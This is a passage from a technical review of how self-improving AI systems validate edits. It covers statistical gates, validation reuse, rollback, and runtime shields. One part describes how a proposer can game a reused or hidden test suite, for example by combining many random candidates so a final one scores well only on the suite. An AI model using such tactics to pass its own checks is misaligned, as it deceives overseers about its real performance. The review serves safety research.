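Here W is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, and s is an estimate of how strongly edits change the conditions of use. The gate accepts the candidate if the adjusted gain is no lower than a small tolerated loss. It widens the error margin if the incumbent's results show a trend over time.

The paper does not prove that this keeps the total error within the budget. The penalty is adequate only if someone knows a reliable upper limit for s. The method for detecting trends comes from work on changes with outside causes, but SEA's own edits may cause the changes here. A proposer that learns from many rounds may also find edits that exploit any error remaining in the test. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee still holds under these conditions, and notes that when an assumption fails, the result is no longer guaranteed but may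 still be true.

SEA's results on real coding tasks don't show whether this gate helps either, since the researchers left it out of those runs because it took too long. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SEA's other methods together raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs.

### Rare violations and average scores

All these rules certify an average score on a declared distribution of cases. Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases.

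Suppose a candidate raises the document agent's success rate from 80 to 85 per cent but makes an unauthorised payment in one case in 10,000, which the incumbent never did. Even if these cases score zero, they lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. The candidate is still better by the stated criterion, so adopting it isn't a false acceptance. The violation has a 39 per cent chance of never appearing in 9,460 random cases. If it appears once, it counts as at most one loss among thousands of comparisons. More testing makes the gate more likely to adopt this candidate, because it estimates the gain more precisely.

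A gate can catch the violation only if it treats unauthorised payments as a separate criterion and rejects any candidate that makes one during the tests. It can also require enough clean tests to put an upper limit on the violation rate, but over many edits this criterion needs its own error budget. With a budget of 0.05, ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean tests for a single candidate. If that budget is shared across a sequence of edits using the same formula as before, it takes about 3,700 clean tests for the first attempt and 12,200 for the hundredth.

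## Limits when validation data is reused and edits never stop

The Statistical Gödel Machine draws fresh cases for every attempt, but many self-modifying systems reuse one validation suite. If earlier scores influence which edits the proposer tries next (statisticians call this adaptive reuse), the suite gradually stops providing independent evidence.

### How a suite wears out

Suppose a suite has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone picks 1,000 candidates before running any of them. For k candidates and n questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

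P(at least one measured score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With these numbers, the bound is 5 per cent when ε is 0.023, so there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values.

This calculation fails if the proposer can use the scores to design later candidates. It could submit 1,000 candidates that answer every question at random, about half of which will score slightly above 50 per cent by luck. It could then reverse every answer given by the rest, so that they also score slightly above 50 per cent, and build a final candidate that gives the majority answer to each question. This candidate will score about 60 per cent on the suite but only 50 per cent on new questions. With a million random candidates, it would get nearly every question in the suite right without the proposer ever seeing the answer key. A proposer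 can make a milder version of the same error unintentionally by keeping and building on each edit that happens to score higher.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the reuse of validation data in machine learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It observes that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions. Kaggle, which hosts competitions, limits how often people can submit and bases the final ranking on held-back cases. This makes the final ranking more reliable, but the public scores can still be inflated.

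Keeping the suite secret does not solve the problem either. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its earlier ones. They suggest running a larger evaluation from time to time to catch losses that a time-limited test misses. Nobody knows how much damage could build up between these evaluations if the proposer adapts to their schedule.

### The Ladder

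Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Their method, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.05, and start with no best error.
2. Measure each new candidate's error on the hidden cases.
3. If it is more than η below the best error so far, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
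4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The random candidates in the example would now be useless to the proposer, because almost none would beat the best score by a full step and the rest would all get the same response.

The proof uses the fact that the published error can improve only about 1/η times. For a proposer with a fixed method, the feedback so far determines the next candidate. Blum and Hardt can therefore list every candidate that any sequence of feedback could lead to, without looking at the hidden cases, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the whole list. The list is very long, but the error bound depends on its length only through the logarithm.

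With 10,000 cases and a step of 0.05, their theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the published best is within 16 points of the true best after 1,000 candidates, and within 19 points after a million. The guarantee is loose because it covers every possible proposer, but it weakens very slowly as candidates are added.

In a simulated attack, the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly as submissions accumulated, while a version of the Ladder had only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two methods gave very similar rankings, which shows that the Ladder did no harm in an ordinary competition. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the evidence that the Ladder protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

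The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-modifying system would face the same problem if it ran ten searches on one suite, each with its own record of the best score, and shared results among them.

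The Ladder's guarantee covers only the published score, so a gate that adopts each new best can still adopt a candidate that is worse than the current version. In the example with 1,000 candidates, measured errors can be off by 11 points, but a candidate needs to beat the published best by only 5. To rule out adopting a worse candidate, this margin, the step, would have to be at least four times the possible measurement error, because the measured errors of both the candidate and the current version are uncertain and the published one is also rounded.

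### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2015, the reusable holdout. It uses a training set, which the proposer can examine freely, and a hidden holdout set. When the proposer asks for a candidate's score, the procedure is:

1. Measure the score on both sets.
2. Compare the two scores, with some random noise added to the comparison.
3. If they are close, report the training score, which the proposer could have calculated anyway.
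4. If they are far apart, report the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.

When the budget runs out, the system needs new holdout data. Until then, the proposer can ask a great many questions, as long as few of them reveal a gap between the two sets. The noise keeps the proposer from working out the result on any single holdout case.

Blum and Hardt cite a result that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient general method can use n data points to accurately answer many more than n² questions when each question can depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best score.

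Both methods limit what the proposer can learn, whereas TRUST's correction assumes that reusing validation data gives a candidate an advantage no larger than a stated bound. Neither method makes the suite cover more cases.

### The Two-Gate rule

Another approach limits which versions edits can ever produce. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) propose accepting a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a margin on the validation data and belongs to a family of models with limited capacity.

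Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, suppose each rule in a family flags invoices above some amount. Depending on the amount chosen, a rule can flag or not flag any single invoice. But no rule in the family can flag a £100 invoice and leave a £200 invoice unflagged, so the capacity is 1.

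The capacity limit must apply to the whole family of models the system could reach through its edits. Limiting each step is not enough, because a family with one model has a capacity of 0, yet a series of edits could move through many such families. Together, their models might produce any pattern of answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that some fixed number of examples is enough to learn well under every distribution of cases if and only if the full set of models an agent can reach by editing itself has finite capacity. An agent can lose this guarantee through edits that each look reasonable. For example, it might fit its data with a polynomial and raise the degree by one whenever that improves the fit.

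Let R(h) be a model's true error and R̂(h) its error on the validation data. Before anyone sees these data, the designers fix a family G that contains the initial model and has a capacity of at most K. They also choose a margin τ and an ε large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R̂(h) is within ε of R(h) for every model in G at once. The gate adopts a candidate only if every model the edited learner could choose is in G and:

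R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ)

Every adopted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ:

R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

The outer steps hold because both models are in G, and the middle step is the acceptance rule. The bound holds for all of G at once, so the probability of failure does not grow with the number of edits. The proposer can use earlier validation results to choose its next edit. An appendix to the paper recommends fresh data in that case, but the proof doesn't require it as long as G and the thresholds stay fixed.

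The required margin is large. Up to a constant and some logarithmic factors, ε is:

√((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

With a capacity of 50, 10,000 validation cases, an error probability of 5 per cent and the constant taken as 1, ε is 0.073. To pass the gate, an edit must therefore cut the measured error by about 14.6 percentage points, plus τ. If the incumbent gets 40 per cent of the cases wrong, at most two more edits can pass on that data, because a third would have to bring the measured error below zero. Reducing the required cut to one point would take about 2.1 million cases.

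A capacity of 50 is also very restrictive. An agent whose edits can only switch 50 fixed instructions on or off has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, and its capacity is at most 50. Because this family is finite, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller required cut of 8.8 points. But if edits can write any text of up to 1,000 basic characters, the same calculation gives a required cut of about 99 points, so the rule would reject almost every useful edit to a prompt.

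Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models often perform far better on new cases than these worst-case bounds suggest. They report no experiments, so there is no evidence of how many useful edits their rule would accept in practice. They also assume that the validation cases are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution, and that no edit can weaken the gate.

### Scrivens's impossibility claim

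The Two-Gate rule allows only a limited number of edits, since the error can't keep falling by τ forever. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate could accept safe edits indefinitely while keeping the total risk finite.

For the nth edit, let uₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and sₙ the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires that:

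- u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … is finite, which limits the risk;
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … is infinite, so that useful acceptances never run out.

The gate receives only certain features of each edit, such as a safety score. The theorem assumes that any set of features that can occur among safe edits can also occur among unsafe ones. It also assumes that uₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p above 1. Under these assumptions, and a technical condition on how much the feature distributions of safe and unsafe edits differ, the two requirements cannot both hold.

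To prove this, let L(x) be how many times more common the features x are among safe edits than among unsafe ones. Then sₙ is the average of L(x) over all unsafe edits, with rejected edits counted as zero. Hölder's inequality, for any α above 1 that keeps C finite, gives:

sₙ ≤ C × uₙ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α

Here C is the average of L(x)^α over unsafe edits, raised to the power 1/α. If uₙ is at most c/nᵖ, then sₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ), and these terms have a finite sum when pβ is above 1. For example, pβ is 1.5 when p = 2 and α = 4. The technical condition ensures that a suitable α exists.

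Suppose the safety scores of unsafe edits follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those of safe edits follow one with mean 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best gate accepts edits above some cutoff:

| Unsafe edits accepted | Cutoff | Safe edits accepted | Edits until the unsafe rates total 1 | Total of the safe rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.2% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.33% | 10,000 | 33 |
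| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.009% | 1,000,000 | 87 |

The last column shows how many edits would be accepted on average if every proposed edit were safe. A system that proposes a million edits under this limit on total risk would therefore adopt at most 87 of them on average.

The theorem does not cover every way of keeping risk finite, as Scrivens acknowledges. For example, if uₙ is 1/(n ln² n) from the third edit on, it shrinks more slowly than the theorem assumes but still has a finite sum. With the two normal distributions, the sₙ then have an infinite sum, so the gate meets both requirements. But acceptances would still be very rare, and the limit of 87 in a million would still apply.

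The requirement on uₙ is also stricter than necessary, because uₙ is only the probability of accepting an edit if it is unsafe. The risk also depends on how often the proposer suggests unsafe edits. If unsafe proposals become rare quickly enough, the expected number of unsafe adoptions can stay finite even with a constant uₙ. Relying on this requires evidence about the proposer.

### More evidence for later edits

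The assumption of a fixed overlap matters most. If the gate sees the same features every time, Scrivens is right that an adaptive gate can only move to a different point on the same trade-off between safe and unsafe acceptances. But more testing improves the trade-off itself.

In the example, suppose the gate can measure an edit's safety score repeatedly, with independent errors. The average of m measurements separates safe from unsafe edits by √m standard deviations instead of one. If the gate sets its cutoff at the average score of safe edits, it always accepts half of them. It can then keep accepting useful edits indefinitely while holding the total of the uₙ below 0.05, using the earlier series 0.05/[n(n + 1)]. This requires 4 measurements for the first edit, 20 for the hundredth and 56 for the millionth.

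This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes the distributions stay the same. Scrivens also proves a version for changing distributions, but it assumes a fixed upper limit on how different the safe and unsafe distributions can become. A gate that collects more and more evidence eventually exceeds any such limit.

More measurements help only if the overlap comes from random error. If an edit makes the document agent pay handwritten invoices without permission, but every test uses typed invoices, the edit will look like a safe one no matter how many tests the gate runs.

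### The classifier experiments

Scrivens tested the theory in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). Both papers are single-author preprints, and no independent replication or reply seems to have appeared. Moser and colleagues study a related question, but their limit comes from what programs can compute and is not a response to Scrivens.

The main experiments use a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each proposed edit adds random noise to the parameters, and about 19 per cent of edits leave the robot safe. Scrivens trained 18 classifiers to recognise safe edits, including random forests and deep networks. None met both requirements. One simple network accepted 42 per cent of safe edits and 37 per cent of unsafe ones. Another, retrained as data accumulated, eventually rejected every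 edit.

These results show that safe and unsafe edits were hard to tell apart, but they are a weak test of the theorem. Most of the classifiers used a fixed threshold, and any gate with a constant false acceptance rate above zero has infinite total risk, so even a good classifier fails by this standard. On artificial data with a separation of two standard deviations, the best classifier accepted 86.4 per cent of safe edits and 18.5 per cent of unsafe ones, which Scrivens also counts as a failure. A more direct test would tighten the threshold with every edit and measure how many safe edits still pass.

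### Verified regions around a safe version

Scrivens proposes avoiding these limits by accepting only edits that stay close to a version already known to be safe. Suppose the robot, running with parameters θ₀, stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a list of test scenarios, and that changing the parameters by a distance d moves its path by at most L × d. Then any version within m/L of θ₀ avoids the obstacles in all those scenarios, because its path moves by less than m. In the main experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted parameters within 0.0073 of θ₀.

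Measuring this distance takes much less computation than simulating the robot. When the system reaches the edge of the region, it can check its current version on all the scenarios and draw a new region around it. With a simulated robot arm, the system used ten such regions to move about 17 times as far as the first region's radius. Its performance improved, and no change it accepted was found to be unsafe.

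Scrivens presents this as an advantage of verification over classification, but the distance check also classifies every edit as acceptable or not. The theorem does not apply to it because safe and unsafe edits do not overlap inside the region. The theorem therefore limits gates that use only features on which safe and unsafe edits overlap, and it would not apply to a classifier that used the distance from θ₀.

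The comparison with the classifiers also favours the distance check. The check accepted no edits of the size that the classifiers had to judge. It accepted all 500 edits that were about 30 times smaller. None of those was unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same result.

The guarantee depends on L, which is hard to calculate for large networks. In many experiments, Scrivens estimated L from a sample of parameter changes and added a safety factor. When the robot arm also had to avoid obstacles, the gate accepted no unsafe versions in four of five runs, but accepted 6 in 400 checks in the other run. The guarantee rules out such errors when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have been false in that run, most likely the estimate of L.

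Even with a correct value of L, the proof covers only the listed scenarios, which in the main experiment were 100 pairs of starting points and targets. A version inside the region could still hit an obstacle from an unlisted starting point. Covering other starting points would also require a bound on how much the robot's path changes with its start, and test points that are close enough together.

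The relevant scenarios are harder to list for a language model. Scrivens fine-tuned the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps. The distance check accepted 158 steps, and a safety test with 10 adversarial prompts approved the other 42. In a second run, which used 50 prompts, the distance check accepted 151 steps, but the safety test rejected 20 of the other 49. The final model failed the 50-prompt test.

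Scrivens concludes that the mechanism works with any safety test, since the distance check accepted a similar share of steps in both runs. But that share does not measure safety. Each region starts from a version that has passed the safety test, so a problem the test misses can be present from the start, and staying close to that version will not remove it.

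## What runs after a failed check or a changed requirement

When a gate rejects a candidate, the incumbent keeps running. This is harmless if the incumbent has the required property, which is an assumption of the induction over accepted edits. But the incumbent may lack that property because the tests missed a fault or because the requirement has changed since the gate accepted the incumbent. In that case, rejecting bad edits doesn't stop the violation.

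To stop a faulty version, the system has to detect the violation, obtain a version without the fault and run that version. The experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* show that a system can complete the first two steps and still leave the faulty version running.

### The keep rule

Suppose that each round produces several candidates, and that the gate tests the incumbent again along with them. Let A be the set of these versions that pass the current tests. The keep rule is:

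xₜ₊₁ = the best version in A, if any version passes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ, if A is empty

"Best" might mean the version that uses the fewest resources to run. If the incumbent fails and a candidate passes, the rule replaces the incumbent. If the incumbent and every candidate fail, the rule keeps the incumbent. A known violation can therefore continue until the proposer produces a passing candidate.

When A is empty, a fallback rule can return to the initial version, pause the system until some version passes, or use validated rollback, which searches the system's history for an earlier version that passes the current tests.

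### A remembered permission

The experiments compared these rules on small programs that should carry out a request only if they have permission. The four kinds of task were reading data during a session, writing files inside an allowed folder, using tools that need approval, and acting with a simulated user's consent. Language models started with a correct program and edited it over many rounds, usually with instructions to lower the running cost without changing what the program does. An independent record of each action showed whether it was authorised. A program counted as fully correct only if it took no unauthorised actions and completed all the permitted work, so a program that refused every request would fail.

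In the experiments on changed requirements, a full permission check cost 12 units and carrying out an action cost 1. Each permission had a version number that changed when someone altered the permission, and looking up this number cost 1 unit. An edited program could save money by doing the full check once, storing the answer, and checking again only when the number changed. Programs that did this passed every test.

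The researchers then let one permission depend on another. For example, a manager might authorise a team leader, who authorises the agent. If someone revokes the manager's authority, the agent loses its permission too, but the version number of the agent's own permission stays the same, so the edited program keeps acting without authorisation. The initial program still works correctly because it does the full check before every action.

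No test of the old requirement could have revealed this fault, because the edited program met the old requirement.

### Old scores and available repairs

In 72 histories, the researchers introduced a new dependency after four rounds of editing. Half used the delegated permissions just described, and in the other half, permission came to depend on how a resource was classified. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol edited, 22 were unsafe after the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

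All the systems received the new requirement and an expanded set of tests. Systems that kept editing the current program and testing the results soon repaired the unsafe programs. Violations persisted in systems that chose versions from an archive by score and kept using scores from before the change.

Such a system makes two choices from its archive, which version to edit next and which version to run. The researchers varied the tests behind each choice separately:

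| Tests for the version to edit | Tests for the version to run | Unsafe versions edited (of 432) | Unsafe versions run (of 432) | Unsafe at the end (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 47 | 132 | 22 |
| Current | Old | 0 | 132 | 22 |
| Old | Current | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 432 versions come from the six rounds after the change in each history. Testing only the version to be edited did not change which versions ran. Testing the version to be run ended the unsafe behaviour on these tests, even when the system was still editing unsafe programs. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, one of that round's new candidates passed the current tests, so the system had a repair but did not use it.

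The same problem occurred in 48 other histories that used existing search software, either OpenEvolve or parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in use up to the hundredth edit, even though each archive contained a correct program. In one history, the system kept choosing the program from edit 3, which had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the current tests. Edits 9 and 13 had produced correct programs. When the researchers updated the stored scores, the system switched to the program from edit 13 before making any new edit.

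They also continued all 48 histories from edit 20 to edit 60, once with the old scores and once with updated ones. They then tested the final programs on cases like those in the expanded suite and on new combinations of events:

| Scores used | Unsafe on familiar kinds of case | Unsafe on new combinations | Fully correct on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
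| Updated | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The 22 failures on familiar cases were acceptance failures, because the system already had tests that would have rejected those programs. The three that remained after the update were coverage failures. In one of these three, the program stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the number, which made the old decision about request B look current. The suite had no test that interleaved requests in this way.

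Further editing can also make a corrected program unsafe again. One history had a correct program at edit 20, an unsafe one at edit 63, a correct one at edit 68 and an unsafe one at edit 93. These were four different programs, so each failure came from new edits and not from the archive returning to an earlier program.

### When every version fails

Updated scores help only if some available version passes. To study what happens when none passes, the researchers took 42 programs that were already failing and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each write two candidates per program. The incumbent and both candidates all failed in 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 cases and in 8 of Sonnet's. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while returning to the initial version restored safety.

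That result follows from the rules, since the initial version was correct and the incumbent was not. The new finding is that even capable models sometimes fail to produce a repair at the first attempt. With weaker models, the failure can last much longer. In a separate set of 198 histories, full testing began in the fourth round and rejected every unsafe program still in use. The keep rule still ran unsafe programs 346 more times, always with code identical to the previous round's. All but one of these cases came from Qwen3 Coder, and they trace back to only nine starting programs, so the figure is not a general failure rate.

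A fallback can also be out of date. In each of the 72 histories, the most recent program to pass the complete old suite was checked against the new requirement. Twenty were unsafe and another 15 had other faults. A system that returns to its "last known good" version without retesting it could replace one unsafe program with another.

Sometimes a changed requirement invalidates every version of the program, including the initial one. The researchers created this situation in 24 histories by adding a requirement for a receipt. One round of new edits repaired the program in 23 histories, and the other took two rounds. In that history, the keep rule ran an unsafe program during the repair, while a rule that paused the system did not. Pausing also stops all permitted work, so the researchers did not count a paused system as correct.

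### Which version to edit next

A system can run one version while it edits another. Most loops edit the incumbent, so if the incumbent is faulty, the next candidate starts from faulty code.

Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder tried to repair 42 failing programs that they had originally produced. They had six rounds to edit either the current program or the initial one, with the same tests, feedback and keep rule in both conditions. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models edited the current program, compared with 1 when they edited the initial program. The initial code already contains the permission checks, so a model that starts from it does not have to work out which check is missing.

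Stronger models gained little from editing the initial program instead of the current one. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs either way, and Sonnet left one unsafe when it edited the current program and none when it edited the initial one.

Editing the initial program can also leave a faulty program running during the repair. With the original three models, the systems ran a correct program in 212 of 252 rounds when the models edited the initial version, compared with 140 when they edited the current one. When the systems ran the initial version whenever nothing passed the check, they ran a correct program in all 252 rounds, even though the models were still editing the faulty code.

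### What the protection costs

These rules do not have to prevent useful optimisation. In the main experiment, 288 histories started from correct programs and ran for 12 rounds. With either full testing from the start or validated rollback, every history ended with a fully correct program. On average, these final programs needed 43.4 and 43.5 per cent fewer resources to run than the initial program, respectively. Systems that edited the current program for efficiency, with only partial testing in the first three rounds, reduced resource use by 60.9 per cent. But only 193 of their 288 final programs were fully correct, and some of the extra reduction probably came from skipping necessary checks.

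The savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of routine requests, the tests cost more than the edits save. With 100 batches per version, validated rollback brings the total cost, including tests, to 65 per cent of the initial program's, and full testing brings it to 63 per cent.

The experiments also made recovery easier than it might be elsewhere. The initial programs were correct, people stated each new requirement exactly, and the tests were correct on the cases they covered. The models that proposed edits did not change during a history. The tasks were small and artificial, although the effect of old scores also appeared with Casbin, a real program for managing permissions. A trial on airline and retail customer service gave mixed results and did not show that unauthorised actions became more common as the agents changed.

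### Admit, reject or abstain

A gate may also lack the evidence to judge a candidate either way. *DoppelVet* describes a gate that can admit, reject or abstain, to address the problem that a safe and an unsafe edit can get the same score. In one of its test environments, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four edits reached the destination in five steps with a reward of 50, but two of them disturbed the sushi. A gate that uses only reward and step count must treat all four alike.

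The gate therefore searches for an alternative edit that gets the same score as the candidate but behaves visibly differently. It runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model whether the candidate is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, showing the two in a different order each time, and averages the answers to get a risk score R. With two thresholds θ_A and θ_R, where θ_A is no higher than θ_R, the rule is:

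- admit the candidate if R < θ_A and it passes a set of fixed checks;
- reject it if R ≥ θ_R or it fails a fixed check;
- abstain otherwise.

The gate also abstains if the two answers disagree or if it finds no suitable alternative.

Rejecting and abstaining both leave the current version in place, so the gate follows the keep rule here. This is cautious when the current version is safe. After a requirement changes, however, the current version may be unsafe, and abstaining on a repair then prolongs the violation. The design handles this separately by monitoring each version after adoption. If the monitor detects a violation, the system restores the version recorded before the update and retests it before work resumes.

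The published experiments test the gate more than this recovery process. One experiment put 464 programs through ten rounds of updates with monitoring and rollback switched off. Under the original gate, 30.39 per cent of the programs were less safe in at least one round than they had been at the start. Under the new gate, only two programs (0.43 per cent) were. These were small programs in simple grid worlds, where the system could try every possible alternative. The effect was much smaller for a language-model agent that used stored memories in customer-service conversations. The agent broke a policy in 34 of 176 conversations under the new gate, compared with 40 under the original.

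### Undoing an edit

Rolling back to an earlier version often takes more than reversing the edit command, because the right way to undo an edit can depend on the state of the system before it. Suppose an edit sets a time limit to 60 seconds. If the limit used to be 30, undoing the edit means setting it back to 30. If there was no limit, it means deleting the setting. After the edit, only the number 60 remains, so the system has to record the old state before making the change.

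*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a language model writes working instructions for undoing its own edits. For each of 600 tasks, the model wrote an edit to an agent's harness, instructions for recording the old state and instructions for undoing the edit. The researchers then applied and reversed each edit from many starting states. An edit passed only if reversing it restored at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets, as well as a set of development states.

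Of the 478 edits that achieved their purpose, 197 (41 per cent) failed this test. A gate that checked only for improvement would have adopted them all. Many of these edits changed things that the available undo commands could not restore, such as the order of the steps an agent passes its messages through. When Sah and colleagues added commands for these cases and gave the model up to four more attempts, it produced working undo instructions for 180 of the 197.

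Undoing one edit is harder after the system has adopted others. The researchers made one edit, then a second, and tried to remove only the first. In 300 tasks, the three methods they compared succeeded this often:

| Method | Second edit to a different part | Second edit to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole harness | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only what the first edit changed | 300 | 159 |
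| Run the model's undo instructions | 243 | 131 |

The model's instructions never succeeded where restoring the affected parts had failed. They might still be useful for things the system can't copy and put back, such as an open network connection, but the comparison does not show this.

Restoring the whole harness scored zero because it also removed the second edit. In an emergency, losing that edit may be acceptable, and a full restore may even be preferable, because it brings back a version the system has already tested. Removing one edit from the middle of a series can create an untested combination.

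Neither method undoes what the agent did while the bad edit was in use. If the document agent has paid an unauthorised invoice, restoring its old instructions doesn't return the money. Sah and colleagues note that irreversible effects need some form of compensation, such as a refund. Their tests do not cover changes to outside services. For actions that nobody can reverse or compensate for, the system has to prevent the first violation.

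### Guarding actions as they happen

Runtime enforcement checks each action as the system runs, like the fixed guard that lets an agent's planner change freely. One version comes from control engineering, where some systems can't stop safely the way a document agent can. An aircraft, for example, can't switch off its controls in flight.

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on those of the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a third part that checks for safety and switches to the simple controller when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one. The approach suits systems that change, the subject of *A Software Architecture for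 Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995).

For example, suppose a fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow but proven method sorts the original list instead. The final answer is correct whatever the fast program does, so that program can change in any way without a new proof. The slow method also limits how long the whole process can take.

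A wrong list does no harm if the checker finds the error before anyone uses the list. A vehicle's controller needs an earlier warning, because the system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, show how to calculate when to intervene in a system that learns by trial and error. Their guard, called a shield, can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

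Designers build the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They can start with the set of all states that obey the rule, then repeatedly remove states from which the environment could force the system out of the set, until no such states remain. Every remaining state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set, and the shield allows only such actions.

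Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 3 metres per step and can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step each time it brakes. It needs 3 metres to stop, 2 in the next step and 1 in the step after. With 2 metres left, the car is still on the road but can no longer stop in time, so the calculation removes that state. With 5 metres left, continuing at the same speed would lead to the removed state, so the shield makes the car brake. With 6 metres left, the shield can leave the choice to the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference, because the shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety.

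The guarantee holds by induction over actions instead of edits. If the system starts in one of the remaining states and every action keeps it in those states, it never breaks the rule, whichever actions the learner chooses.

### What a guard can protect and what it must observe

Shields enforce safety properties in the technical sense, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite point and later behaviour can't undo it. "Never pay an invoice without approval" is a safety property. Alshiekh and colleagues give another example, that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. "Pay every approved invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the payment could always still come. Adding a 30-day deadline would make it one, but a guard couldn't enforce the deadline by blocking actions and would have to make the payment itself.

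The guard also has to observe the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. For the rule about approved invoices, it needs the amount, the recipient and the current permission. If it relied on the version number of the agent's own permission, it would fail in the same way as the edited program did after the manager lost authority. It must read the permission at the moment of the action, since someone could revoke it after an earlier check. A rule that allows three uses of a permission also requires a reliable count of past uses. As with the planner's guard, every action has to pass through this guard.

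A shield that plans ahead needs a model that includes everything the environment might do. If the model in the car's shield covers only dry roads, the shield will brake too late on ice. The model can be simplified by omitting details that don't affect the rule, but it must include every possible danger.

Translating a proven rule into working code can also introduce errors, as it did in the checker for Scratch programs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a tool called ModelPlex that generates the monitor automatically from the formal model used in the proof, so the code is less likely to differ from the proof.

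Language-model agents act in environments that are much harder to model, so their guards often apply rules to tool calls. Sah and colleagues mention two examples, AgentSpec and VIGIL. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. VIGIL can also restrict the order of calls, their contents and where the values in them come from. Such rules can enforce a ban on unapproved payments without predicting what the agent will do next. They are less suited to preventing harm that builds up over several steps that each look acceptable.

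A changed requirement can also make the guard out of date. If the guard's rules don't include the new dependency between permissions, it will approve the same actions as the faulty program. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* tested changed requirements without a guard, so its results do not show how well one would work after such a change.

### Permitted work left undone

The main experiment included a guard, which prevented every unauthorised action. But only 253 of the 288 final programs were fully correct, and the other 35 failed to do some of the required work. Under validated rollback, all 288 were fully correct.

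A guard can stop a wrong action, but it usually can't supply a missing one. Suppose an edited program stores a permission refusal and never checks again. After someone grants the permission, the program still doesn't act on the request, so the guard has no action to check.

Blocking an action can also leave a task half finished. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the guard then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight, although the agent did nothing unauthorised. To prevent this, the guard would have to treat the cancellation and the booking as one operation, or confirm that the agent can make the booking before allowing the cancellation. If the guard can't reach the permission service, it has to refuse every request to stay safe, including those it would normally allow.

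A guard works better alongside a fallback than in place of one. The guard can stop a forbidden action immediately, and the system can retest the current version if an unusual number of actions are blocked. If that version fails, validated rollback can restore an earlier version that also completes the permitted work.

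## Consequences for the oversight of self-improving systems

A company that runs a self-improving system might assure a regulator, a customer or its own safety team that every accepted edit passed validation. This could be true even if the only test was whether the program starts. To judge whether a property has survived the edits, an overseer needs answers to six more questions:

| Question | Why it matters |
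|---|---|
| Which property did the tests check? | A suite that scores only correct answers can miss an unauthorised payment. |
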